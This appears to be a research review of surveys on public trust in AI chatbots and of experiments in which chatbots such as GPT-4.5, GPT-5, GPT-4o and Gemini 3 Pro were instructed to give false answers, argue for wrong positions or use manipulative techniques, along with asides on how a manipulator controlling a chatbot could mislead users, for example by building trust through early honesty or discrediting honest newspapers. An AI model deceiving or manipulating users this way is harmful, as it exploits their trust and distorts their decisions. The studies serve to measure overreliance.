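|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | Everyone, 48 countries and territories | News in chatbot answers, most of the time | 20% |
| Egan and colleagues | Chatbot users | The same | 44% |
| Egan and colleagues | Non-users | The same | 17% |
| Simon | People who asked AI factual questions, nine countries | The answers | 75% |
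| Simon | People who asked AI for advice | The answers | 76% |
| Simon | People who used AI for news | The answers | 72% |
| Plainspoke | US adults who had seen AI search summaries | The information, at least some trust | 58% |

### Users and non-users

The first three rows may look odd, because 20% is so close to the figure for non-users. They fit together if users are a small minority. Let *u* be the share of people who are users. Then

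0.44*u* + 0.17(1 − *u*) = 0.20

which gives 0.27*u* = 0.03, so *u* is about 0.11, or 11%. The percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. The survey found that 10% of people had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, and with that share the overall figure comes to 19.7%, which rounds to 20%.

The calculation also shows that the 44% must describe people who use chatbots for news. If "users" meant everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose, and half the population did so, overall trust would be about 30%. The "non-users" therefore include many people who ask chatbots about recipes or spreadsheets every week, so the 17% does not measure trust among people who avoid AI altogether.

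Suppose 100 of 1,000 people use chatbots for news, and 44 of those users and 153 of the other 900 people trust chatbot news. Most people who trust it therefore don't use it, but 22% of them do, compared with 7% of people who don't trust it. This agrees with the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which says that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to get news from them. The other 56 users did not agree that they could trust chatbot news most of the time, though some of them may have had no opinion.

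It is harder to explain why 44% of news users trusted chatbots in one survey and 72% in the other. The more likely explanation is the wording of the questions. Someone can be satisfied with the answers they have had but hesitate to say that chatbots in general are right about the news most of the time. The choice of countries probably isn't the reason, since most of the nine are rich democracies, and the larger survey found chatbot news less popular in the United States and Europe than elsewhere.

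The high trust reported by users also comes from a minority of the population. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed every year since 2024, 18% of people had used AI in the past week to answer factual questions, 20% for advice and 9% for news. If the nine-country trust figures hold in these six countries, about 14% of the population used AI for factual questions and trusted the answers. The equivalent figures are about 15% for advice and 6% for news.

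AI search summaries reach far more people than chatbots do as a source of news. In August 2026, 83% of American adults said they came across the summaries at least rarely. If 58% of those people trusted them at least some, then 48% of all adults both saw and trusted them, up from 39% in 2025 by the same calculation. Anyone trying to influence Americans' beliefs would find a much larger trusting audience on the search page than among people who get their news from chatbots, though that audience is probably less attentive on average.

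### Speed and reliability as reasons for use

In the nine-country study, 64% of respondents cited faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, and 56% cited being able to converse with it. Only 21% cited getting more reliable information than they did elsewhere. Simon concludes that trust is not the main reason people use these systems.

This is compatible with 75% trusting the factual answers, because people can think a chatbot reliable enough to trust without choosing it for being more reliable than other sources.

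The difference matters for manipulation. People who use a chatbot for speed have a reason not to check its answers, since checking uses up the time they saved. They may also be slow to leave if its accuracy slips, because they did not choose it for accuracy. But they have no special loyalty to it as an authority, and might readily switch to another source that was just as quick.

The nine-country study tested people's knowledge of AI with a bank of 52 true-or-false items. Among people equally aware of AI, those who knew more used and trusted it slightly less, which fg-zettelkasten attributes to knowledge of its limitations. The effect is small, so teaching people how AI works might not make them much more sceptical.

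### Doubts about AI companies

Many people who accept AI answers have doubts about the industry that produces them. In Pew's February survey, 40% of Americans expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, and about six in ten had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effects on society and on themselves, yet they use chatbots more. In the 2025 survey, they were twice as likely as those 65 and over to find AI summaries very or extremely useful.

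In Sperber and colleagues' terms, these people seem to doubt the companies' benevolence more than the chatbots' competence. This doubt could protect them if it made them read answers more carefully. But people may not think about their opinion of the industry when they ask about a tax form, and the figures suggest that many judge the companies and the chatbots separately. The figures can't show how many, because much of the distrust may come from the half of Americans who don't use chatbots.

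### Comparisons between countries and with other institutions

The United Kingdom has the lowest trust in chatbot news, at 6%, and the lowest use, at 4%. In South Korea, use doubled in a year to 14%. Across the 48 countries and territories, differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use, compared with 49% for news on social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this gap exists because people see social media news while doing other things, whether or not they trust it, but have to decide to ask a chatbot.

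The 81% figure describes countries, not individuals. A young population or a weak press could lead to both high trust and high use in a country, without trust or use causing the other. The calculation also includes samples from India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa that consist mainly of English speakers and do not represent the whole population.

More people trust news in general (37%) than trust news from chatbots (20%), although the 37% is the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. In the United States, only 25% trust most news most of the time. Among users, 44% trust chatbot news, but comparing this with the 37% of the public who trust news in general doesn't show that users prefer chatbots to journalists. People who use chatbots for news follow the news unusually keenly, and they may also trust newspapers more than average.

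Whether people trust AI more than government depends on what level of trust in AI is counted. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service poll in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government. That is less than half of the 58% who trust AI summaries at least some, but more than four times the 6% who trusted them a lot in 2025.

A poll is more useful for comparing trust in AI and in politicians when it asks the same people about both. *Un sondage l'affirme* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of a survey by the polling company Ipsos, people in France gave more credence to AI assistants than to politicians and members of the government. But people want different things from assistants and politicians. They may trust an assistant to explain a pension rule and a minister to keep a promise, so a lower score for ministers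 doesn't mean that voters would let an assistant choose their policies.

### Health, money and voting

The nine-country figures don't show whether people trust AI less on questions about health, money and voting, where an error could do more harm, than on everyday questions. Trust hardly varies by use, at 75% for facts, 76% for advice and 72% for news, but each category can include both high and low stakes. A factual question might be about a film or a drug dose, and advice might be about a recipe or a mortgage. Each figure also comes only from people who had chosen to use AI for that purpose, so those who thought it too risky would be missing.

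The evidence on how often people use chatbots for information and advice is better than the evidence on how far they trust the answers. In Pew's February survey, no more than a quarter of American adults used chatbots for medical advice, while about four in ten used them to search for information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% used them for information about the midterm elections, mostly about candidates or issues.

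The low figure for elections could mean that people are wary of chatbots on politics, or that they looked for little election information anywhere. Either way, it limits how many voters someone could influence through chatbots' answers to direct questions about an election. Still, 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people, and the figure leaves out anyone who only read an AI summary after an ordinary search.

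In the Reuters Institute's 48-country survey, 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right used chatbots for news, compared with 10% overall. Many of these users probably have firm views and would be hard to persuade, though they might still believe a chatbot's answer on an issue they have thought less about, such as a local bus tax.

### What people say about checking

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. The chatbot figure is 26% in Denmark and 56% in South Korea. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% say they wanted to verify the story, compared with 36% for search and 33% for social media. If frequent clickers have the same motives as occasional ones, around 18% of chatbot news users often click through and do so at least partly to verify.

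Reuters Institute researchers warn that the survey figures for clicking may be too high, because people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have. Records of actual browsing give lower numbers. Pew's analysis of Google users in March 2025 (Lieb (2025), *Google users are less likely to click on links*) found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. These figures are only loosely comparable with the surveys, since they cover searches of every kind, many of which needed no checking. Google may also show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer can settle, which would explain part of the gap between the two rates. In an August 2025 Morning Consult poll, one American in ten said they read only the summary (*Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025)).

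In Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. Plainspoke reasonably takes this as a sign that they aren't accepting everything on faith, but people can report only the errors they notice, and they notice errors most easily on subjects they already know. In the same survey, 29% said it was easy to tell what was true in chatbot news, 36% found it difficult, and 34% weren't sure.

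People who check what an AI tells them may also end up back at AI. Reed (2026) reports in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten Americans get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to find out whether a story is true. Google usually doesn't show AI summaries for searches about breaking news, but it does for many background questions. Someone who doubts Gemini's account of a policy and looks it up on Google might therefore read a second answer from the same company's AI and treat it as independent confirmation.

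A third of people who get news from chatbots had asked one in the past week to find or evaluate a news source. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A manipulator who controlled a chatbot could answer such requests by discrediting honest newspapers.

### Cause and effect

Surveys that collect answers only once can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, and people who try them may come to trust them because most of the answers are good. Users who have a bad experience may also stop using them, which would raise average trust among the remaining users even if none of them trusted chatbots more than before.

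Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, the most common major reason given is lack of interest, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. AI summaries offer a partial test of the second, because people see them without choosing to. As the summaries spread between 2025 and 2026, trust among those who had seen them rose by five points. If the spread had only added reluctant people to this group, trust would probably have fallen. But the summaries may also have become more accurate, in which case people were responding sensibly to a better product. Following the same people for several years, and recording when they first use a chatbot, would give a clearer answer.

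A survey cannot establish whether people would follow a false answer. Respondents can say whether they would follow an answer they knew to be wrong, but the danger is in answers they don't recognise as wrong. To study those, researchers have to supply the errors themselves, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. People with access to wrong AI advice in that study almost stopped admitting that they didn't know.

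## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

In most experiments that give people false answers, participants answer each question twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. This two-round design comes from older research on human advisers. Because the researchers choose both the question and the advice, they know when following the advice is a mistake.

If the answer is a number, they can also measure how far the participant moved. The **weight on advice** is

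(revised answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a voter guesses that a sales tax for buses would cost a typical household $100 a year. She then sees a chatbot's estimate of $40 and revises her guess to $80. Her weight on the chatbot's advice is (80 − 100) / (40 − 100), or one third. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's figure. People usually give human advisers a weight of about one third, according to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, although they would be more accurate if they gave the advice a weight of one half.

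Most recent experiments with chatbots use puzzles or quiz questions on which a compromise between the person's own answer and the AI's makes no sense. They measure how many people end up giving the AI's answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two older findings about computer advice that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation. Both could be true if people trust a machine at first and lose that trust when they catch it in an error. In that case, someone who never learns of the errors would keep trusting it.

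### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people's reliance on the advice. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The students got 49% right, no better than guessing.

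Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer and was right about half the time.

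The main measure, "persuader success", is the share of students who ended up choosing the adviser's answer. On the last question, it was 95% for the adviser that had always been right, 80% for the one that had been right half the time and 61% for the one that had never been right. The second measure is the shift in confidence, on a scale where going from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other counts as 100 points. The average shifts were 48, 30 and 19 points, respectively.

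So most students followed an adviser that they had just seen fail four times in a row. But the 61% overstates its influence. The researchers had picked a last question that the student was very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%, and an unsure person may well choose the other answer the second time even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

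The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. All three advisers were then almost equally successful at persuading students on the last question. The third experiment, with 420 students, randomized who saw the correct answers. It also made persuasion harder by using a last question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students got a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers.

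| Experiment and adviser | Saw correct answers? | Average confidence before the last question | Success of adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
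| 3, one-line AI hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line AI hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The students who never saw the correct answers did not learn to discount the bad adviser. In the third experiment, it even did slightly better than the good one, though that difference could be chance. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, however, the adviser that was always wrong won over only 53% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the adviser that was always right. But the students who had resisted the wrong adviser then followed it on the last question as readily as anyone else. They seem to have rejected particular answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

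Even students who concluded that the adviser was unreliable often followed it. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its last answer. A survey of their trust would have given a misleading picture of their behavior. They were about as likely to attribute the adviser's errors to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead them, which were the real cause. People who mistake deception for incompetence may keep using the system in the hope of better answers.

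Jones and colleagues had expected students to trust a good adviser more as it proved itself. But in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After it had given four right answers in a row, this rose only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploratory comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was telling the truth found a larger rise, from 74% to 90%. A hostile adviser of the kind Sobel described might therefore gain something from a period of honesty, but it would have most of the trust it needed from the start.

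### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment recruited 386 American adults online, 123 of whom played the adviser. Over all five conversations, persuader success was 83% for GPT-5 and 65% for the human advisers, including conversations in which the adviser argued for what the participant already thought. Among people who disagreed with their adviser on the first question, it was 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for the human advisers.

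This does not show that people trust a source more because it is an AI. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Participants with a human adviser were no more likely to be persuaded if they thought their adviser was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Doctors or physics teachers might have done much better.

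Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage. On the last question of the first experiment, its success rate was 76% when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, which is no real difference. In the fourth experiment, its rate was 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, though that gap might be due to chance. The rates for human advisers were 65% and 33%. Jones and colleagues then combined, from all four experiments, the conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. In those conversations, its success rate was 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones.

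Almost all of this advantage came from participants who were already confident. Among people who were 50% sure of their first answer, the estimated advantage of truth was about 1 percentage point, but among those who were 90% sure it was 17 points. But confidence is an imperfect defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Some of truth's advantage may also have come from the AI giving up when it had to argue for a falsehood. It did so in 8% of these conversations across the four experiments, most often when participants resisted. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often.

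The first three experiments used students at one American university, and none of the four experiments paid people for being right. The researchers told everyone not to look anything up, so the results apply to people who can't or don't check. In the first two experiments, the instructions did not say that the adviser was an AI, but they warned that it might be wrong, which may have reduced reliance.

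### An optional chatbot that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask the AI. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

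Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o for each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
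|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% covers only the occasions on which people chose to ask the chatbot. Some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it averages over everyone who had access. People consulted the chatbot that gave wrong answers on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was available. If access did harm only through consultation, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when people asked (14.3 divided by 0.528).

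Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, this time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They also did not consult the chatbot more often, perhaps because asking it took time too.

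The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

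Payment and feedback improved people's accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Without them, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a gap of about 12 points. Listening to the chatbot therefore reduced accuracy more when people tried harder, though these gaps are imprecise because each participant faced only one puzzle without the chatbot.

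### Trust or saved effort

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still settled on the wrong answer, 10 cents, would also count. The 73% therefore measures how often people ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, and is weaker evidence of whether they had stopped thinking.

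Some evidence suggests that trust plays a part. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and accepted more of its wrong answers. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so a satisfying experience with the chatbot could have raised their scores. Other results suggest that people accepted wrong answers to save effort. Those who enjoy thinking hard were less misled, and payment with feedback doubled rejections of wrong answers, so people were probably able to spot the errors.

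Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline any question. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows the results of an experiment with 843 people.

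| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment made people ask the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and reject more of its answers. Even so, someone with average results would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, because roughly three quarters of the answers would be wrong. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a search summary, and only 1% of unpaid participants' responses were refusals to answer.

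Payment alone therefore helped, as theories of epistemic vigilance predict, but most of the effect of AI remained. Ten cents is very little, and a larger payment might have helped more. The questions were also deliberately chosen as a worst case. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that was usually right, though giving an answer would often be sensible in that case.

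Saved effort can't fully explain these results. Leaving the box blank was easiest and counted as declining to answer, but people typed in the AI's answer instead. They also treated that answer as more than a guess. In an experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Trust in the source doesn't fully explain the AI's influence either. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a bare hint from an AI won over 17% of students and a conversation with one won over 42%, even though reading an argument takes more effort than reading one line. If trust were enough, the two should have worked about equally well. Much of the influence probably comes from the explanation, which makes the answer look right even to people with no particular faith in AI. A manipulator could therefore use a chatbot to persuade people who say they distrust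 chatbots.

### When people check

In most of these experiments, people could not look up the answer, or the researchers did not record whether they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from the later steps of verification and reliance. It finds that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few measure scepticism or verification.

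*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is an exception. Its 199 participants were given six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded which sites participants visited.

Use of sources other than AI tools varied far more between people than between questions. Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI site on every one of the six questions, while 63 did so on none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answer.

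Participants who checked answers on a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This is probably partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources disagree or invite confusion. One question was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but someone who had just read the chatbot's answer, Venezuela, could find web pages that seemed to confirm it. People who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, though this would be less reassuring if those tools had the same owner or drew on the same planted stories.

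Half of the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot with emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who saw a neutral version. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided what to believe.

Everyday checking is probably rarer than these results suggest. Many people dropped out when they heard they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them and had a search button in front of them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any system tested. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

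In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined what users typed after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something they could check, all from real conversations. In 28.7% of cases, users asked for evidence, asked whether the answer was right, or disputed it. The users had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers use them, and a language model sorted the replies. The records don't show whether anyone opened another website, and they leave out the last answer in each conversation, which the user might have checked elsewhere or simply acted on.

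A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have misled them. The answers gave users little help in checking them. Although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, which can make an answer sound better supported, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

Warnings and interface changes have mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings that AI can make mistakes do little, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail seem more promising. Some displays may discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one kind of display of the model's uncertainty clicked on links less often than a comparison group, possibly because they felt able to judge the answer from the display. Relying on the display is efficient if it is accurate, but a company that wanted to mislead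 its users would control both the display and the answer.

### Questions on which people have no firm view

The experiments suggest that people are easiest to mislead when they don't know what to think. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' advisers won over 89% of students who were unsure of their answer, and 44% of those who were almost certain of it, even though the almost certain students had been right. Being right gave unsure students almost no protection. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, many people without AI left the question blank because they had no answer, while nearly everyone with AI available gave an answer, which was usually wrong.

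A voter asking a chatbot about the bus tax is in a similar position. She knows little that would help her check the answer, and she may never learn whether it was right. Her case is closest to the experiments without feedback, where constant errors did not reduce participants' trust in the adviser.

But voting on a ballot proposal differs from solving a puzzle. If the chatbot invents a low figure for the cost to households, she may accept the figure and still vote no because she dislikes the mayor or never takes the bus. People also have less reason to defend an opinion about billiard balls than one their friends share, and Jones and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to questions on which people have strong views tied to their identity. These experiments did not include a policy question on which people had no view, which would fall somewhere between a puzzle and a question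 tied to identity.

The experiments also don't show whether someone would be more careful with an AI's answer about a painkiller than with one about tax. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier and less risky topics within the same experiment, so this research can't establish whether the topic itself makes people check. Experiments with payments of a few cents show only that people respond somewhat to a small personal loss. The effects might also be short-lived, since Jones and colleagues asked for the new answer right after the conversation and did not ask again later.

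## Experiments on decisions with real consequences

Other researchers have studied how people treat higher-stakes AI advice about illness, money, military force and politics. They can't let participants come to serious harm, so most simulate the stakes or ask people to imagine them, and the rest use small real stakes.

### Health

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. Those doctors wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. Four physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy.

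When participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than random guessing. A second group, who did not know the source, rated the trustworthiness of low-accuracy AI answers at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. These participants also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they were to follow the advice. The averages, in the same order, were 3.85, 4.00 and 3.68, and these differences could be due to chance.

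The "low accuracy" group included answers that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate answers without knowing the source, they rated the AI's answers and the doctors' about equally accurate. So some of the advice that participants failed to reject may not have been very bad.

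Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had people use chatbots to reach a decision. In this randomised trial, 1,298 British adults read about patients such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

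Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Part of the loss came from people giving the chatbot incomplete information, as they did at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and people then dropped many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and 39% of the conditions in people's final lists were right, so people chose among the suggestions little better than at random.

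Participants would have done better by deferring blindly to the chatbot. If they had copied down every condition it mentioned, they would have named a relevant one about two thirds of the time, roughly twice as often as they did. They did worse because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A manipulator might get more of its message across than these chatbots did, because it could repeat a single claim instead of offering several possibilities.

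Nobody in either study was ill, and Bean and colleagues paid every participant £2.25 regardless of how well they chose. The studies therefore measured how well people can judge medical advice, but not how much harder they would try if they had the symptoms themselves.

### Money

Participants in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) could lose money by taking bad advice. The team had outlined the design in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). A player either keeps a sum of money or sends all of it to a partner. Money that is sent triples, and the partner then returns half or keeps everything. Players change partners every round, and in one round either an AI or a human expert gives them advice based on the new partner's past decisions.

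Suppose the sum is $10. A partner who shares sends back $15, so sending the money pays off on average only if the chance of sharing is above two thirds. If the partner has shared in one of four earlier rounds, that chance is probably closer to a quarter, and sending the money would return $3.75 on average. A player who sends it anyway because an AI said so loses about $6.25 on average. Bad advice can also hurt the partner. If the AI wrongly warns against someone who would have shared, the player misses a $5 gain and the partner misses $15.

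In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil and colleagues found that participants followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own judgement. This often cost them money and harmed third parties. They received advice only once, so they had no record of good advice to justify their trust.

Real money did not prevent overreliance in that game, but changing how people are paid can reduce it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people who work with AI often have poorly designed incentives that encourage them to accept its advice. In an experiment with 180 participants, payment schemes designed to correct this significantly reduced overreliance. This agrees with the puzzle experiment that combined payment with feedback.

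### Finance, health and public policy compared

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the same basic experimental design for three topics, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to persuade them to take one side of a question. Others turned over on-screen cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers gave one version of the AI a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They told another version to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

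In the finance study, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their plan. In the health study, they chose between two food supplements and could then give up part of a bonus for a supplement trial. In the policy study, they took a position on an issue such as police use of facial recognition and could then donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. The funds, supplements and groups were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

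| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: put up money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: put up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: put up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the side that the AI or the cards opposed.

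The AI did worst in health, where participants also found it more repetitive and rated its knowledge between 2.8 and 3.3 out of 5, compared with above 4 in the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it less engaging. The health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, also changed more minds than the finance or policy cards, so the AI was compared with a stronger alternative. The weaker result in health therefore may not mean that people are more careful about health decisions.

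The AI's advantage over the cards was much smaller for money than for opinions. In finance, the manipulative version led the cards by 30 percentage points at getting people to change sides, but by only 10 points at getting them to stake their bonus. The lead fell from 18 points to 3 in policy and from 9 points to 1 in health, and the 3-point and 1-point leads could be due to chance. The comparison is rough, because the money figures include people who agreed with the AI from the start, and many people wouldn't donate to any campaign. Still, a researcher who measured only opinions would have greatly overestimated the AI's influence on spending.

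In the policy conversations, the AI used a manipulative technique in 30% of its replies when told to manipulate people, compared with 9% when given only a hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views, while blaming another group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, since the AI may have tried fear on people who were already resisting. For most purposes, a company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot argue for one side without telling it to manipulate them. Changing people's choice of supplement was an exception, since only the manipulative version was more effective than the cards.

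### Military force

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone strikes. In the first, 135 people saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot warned them that it could be wrong.

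Participants' first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In 62% of cases, they also reversed their decision about whether to fire. Reversing the same share of answers at random would have cut their accuracy to about 46%, so they weren't following the robot entirely blindly.

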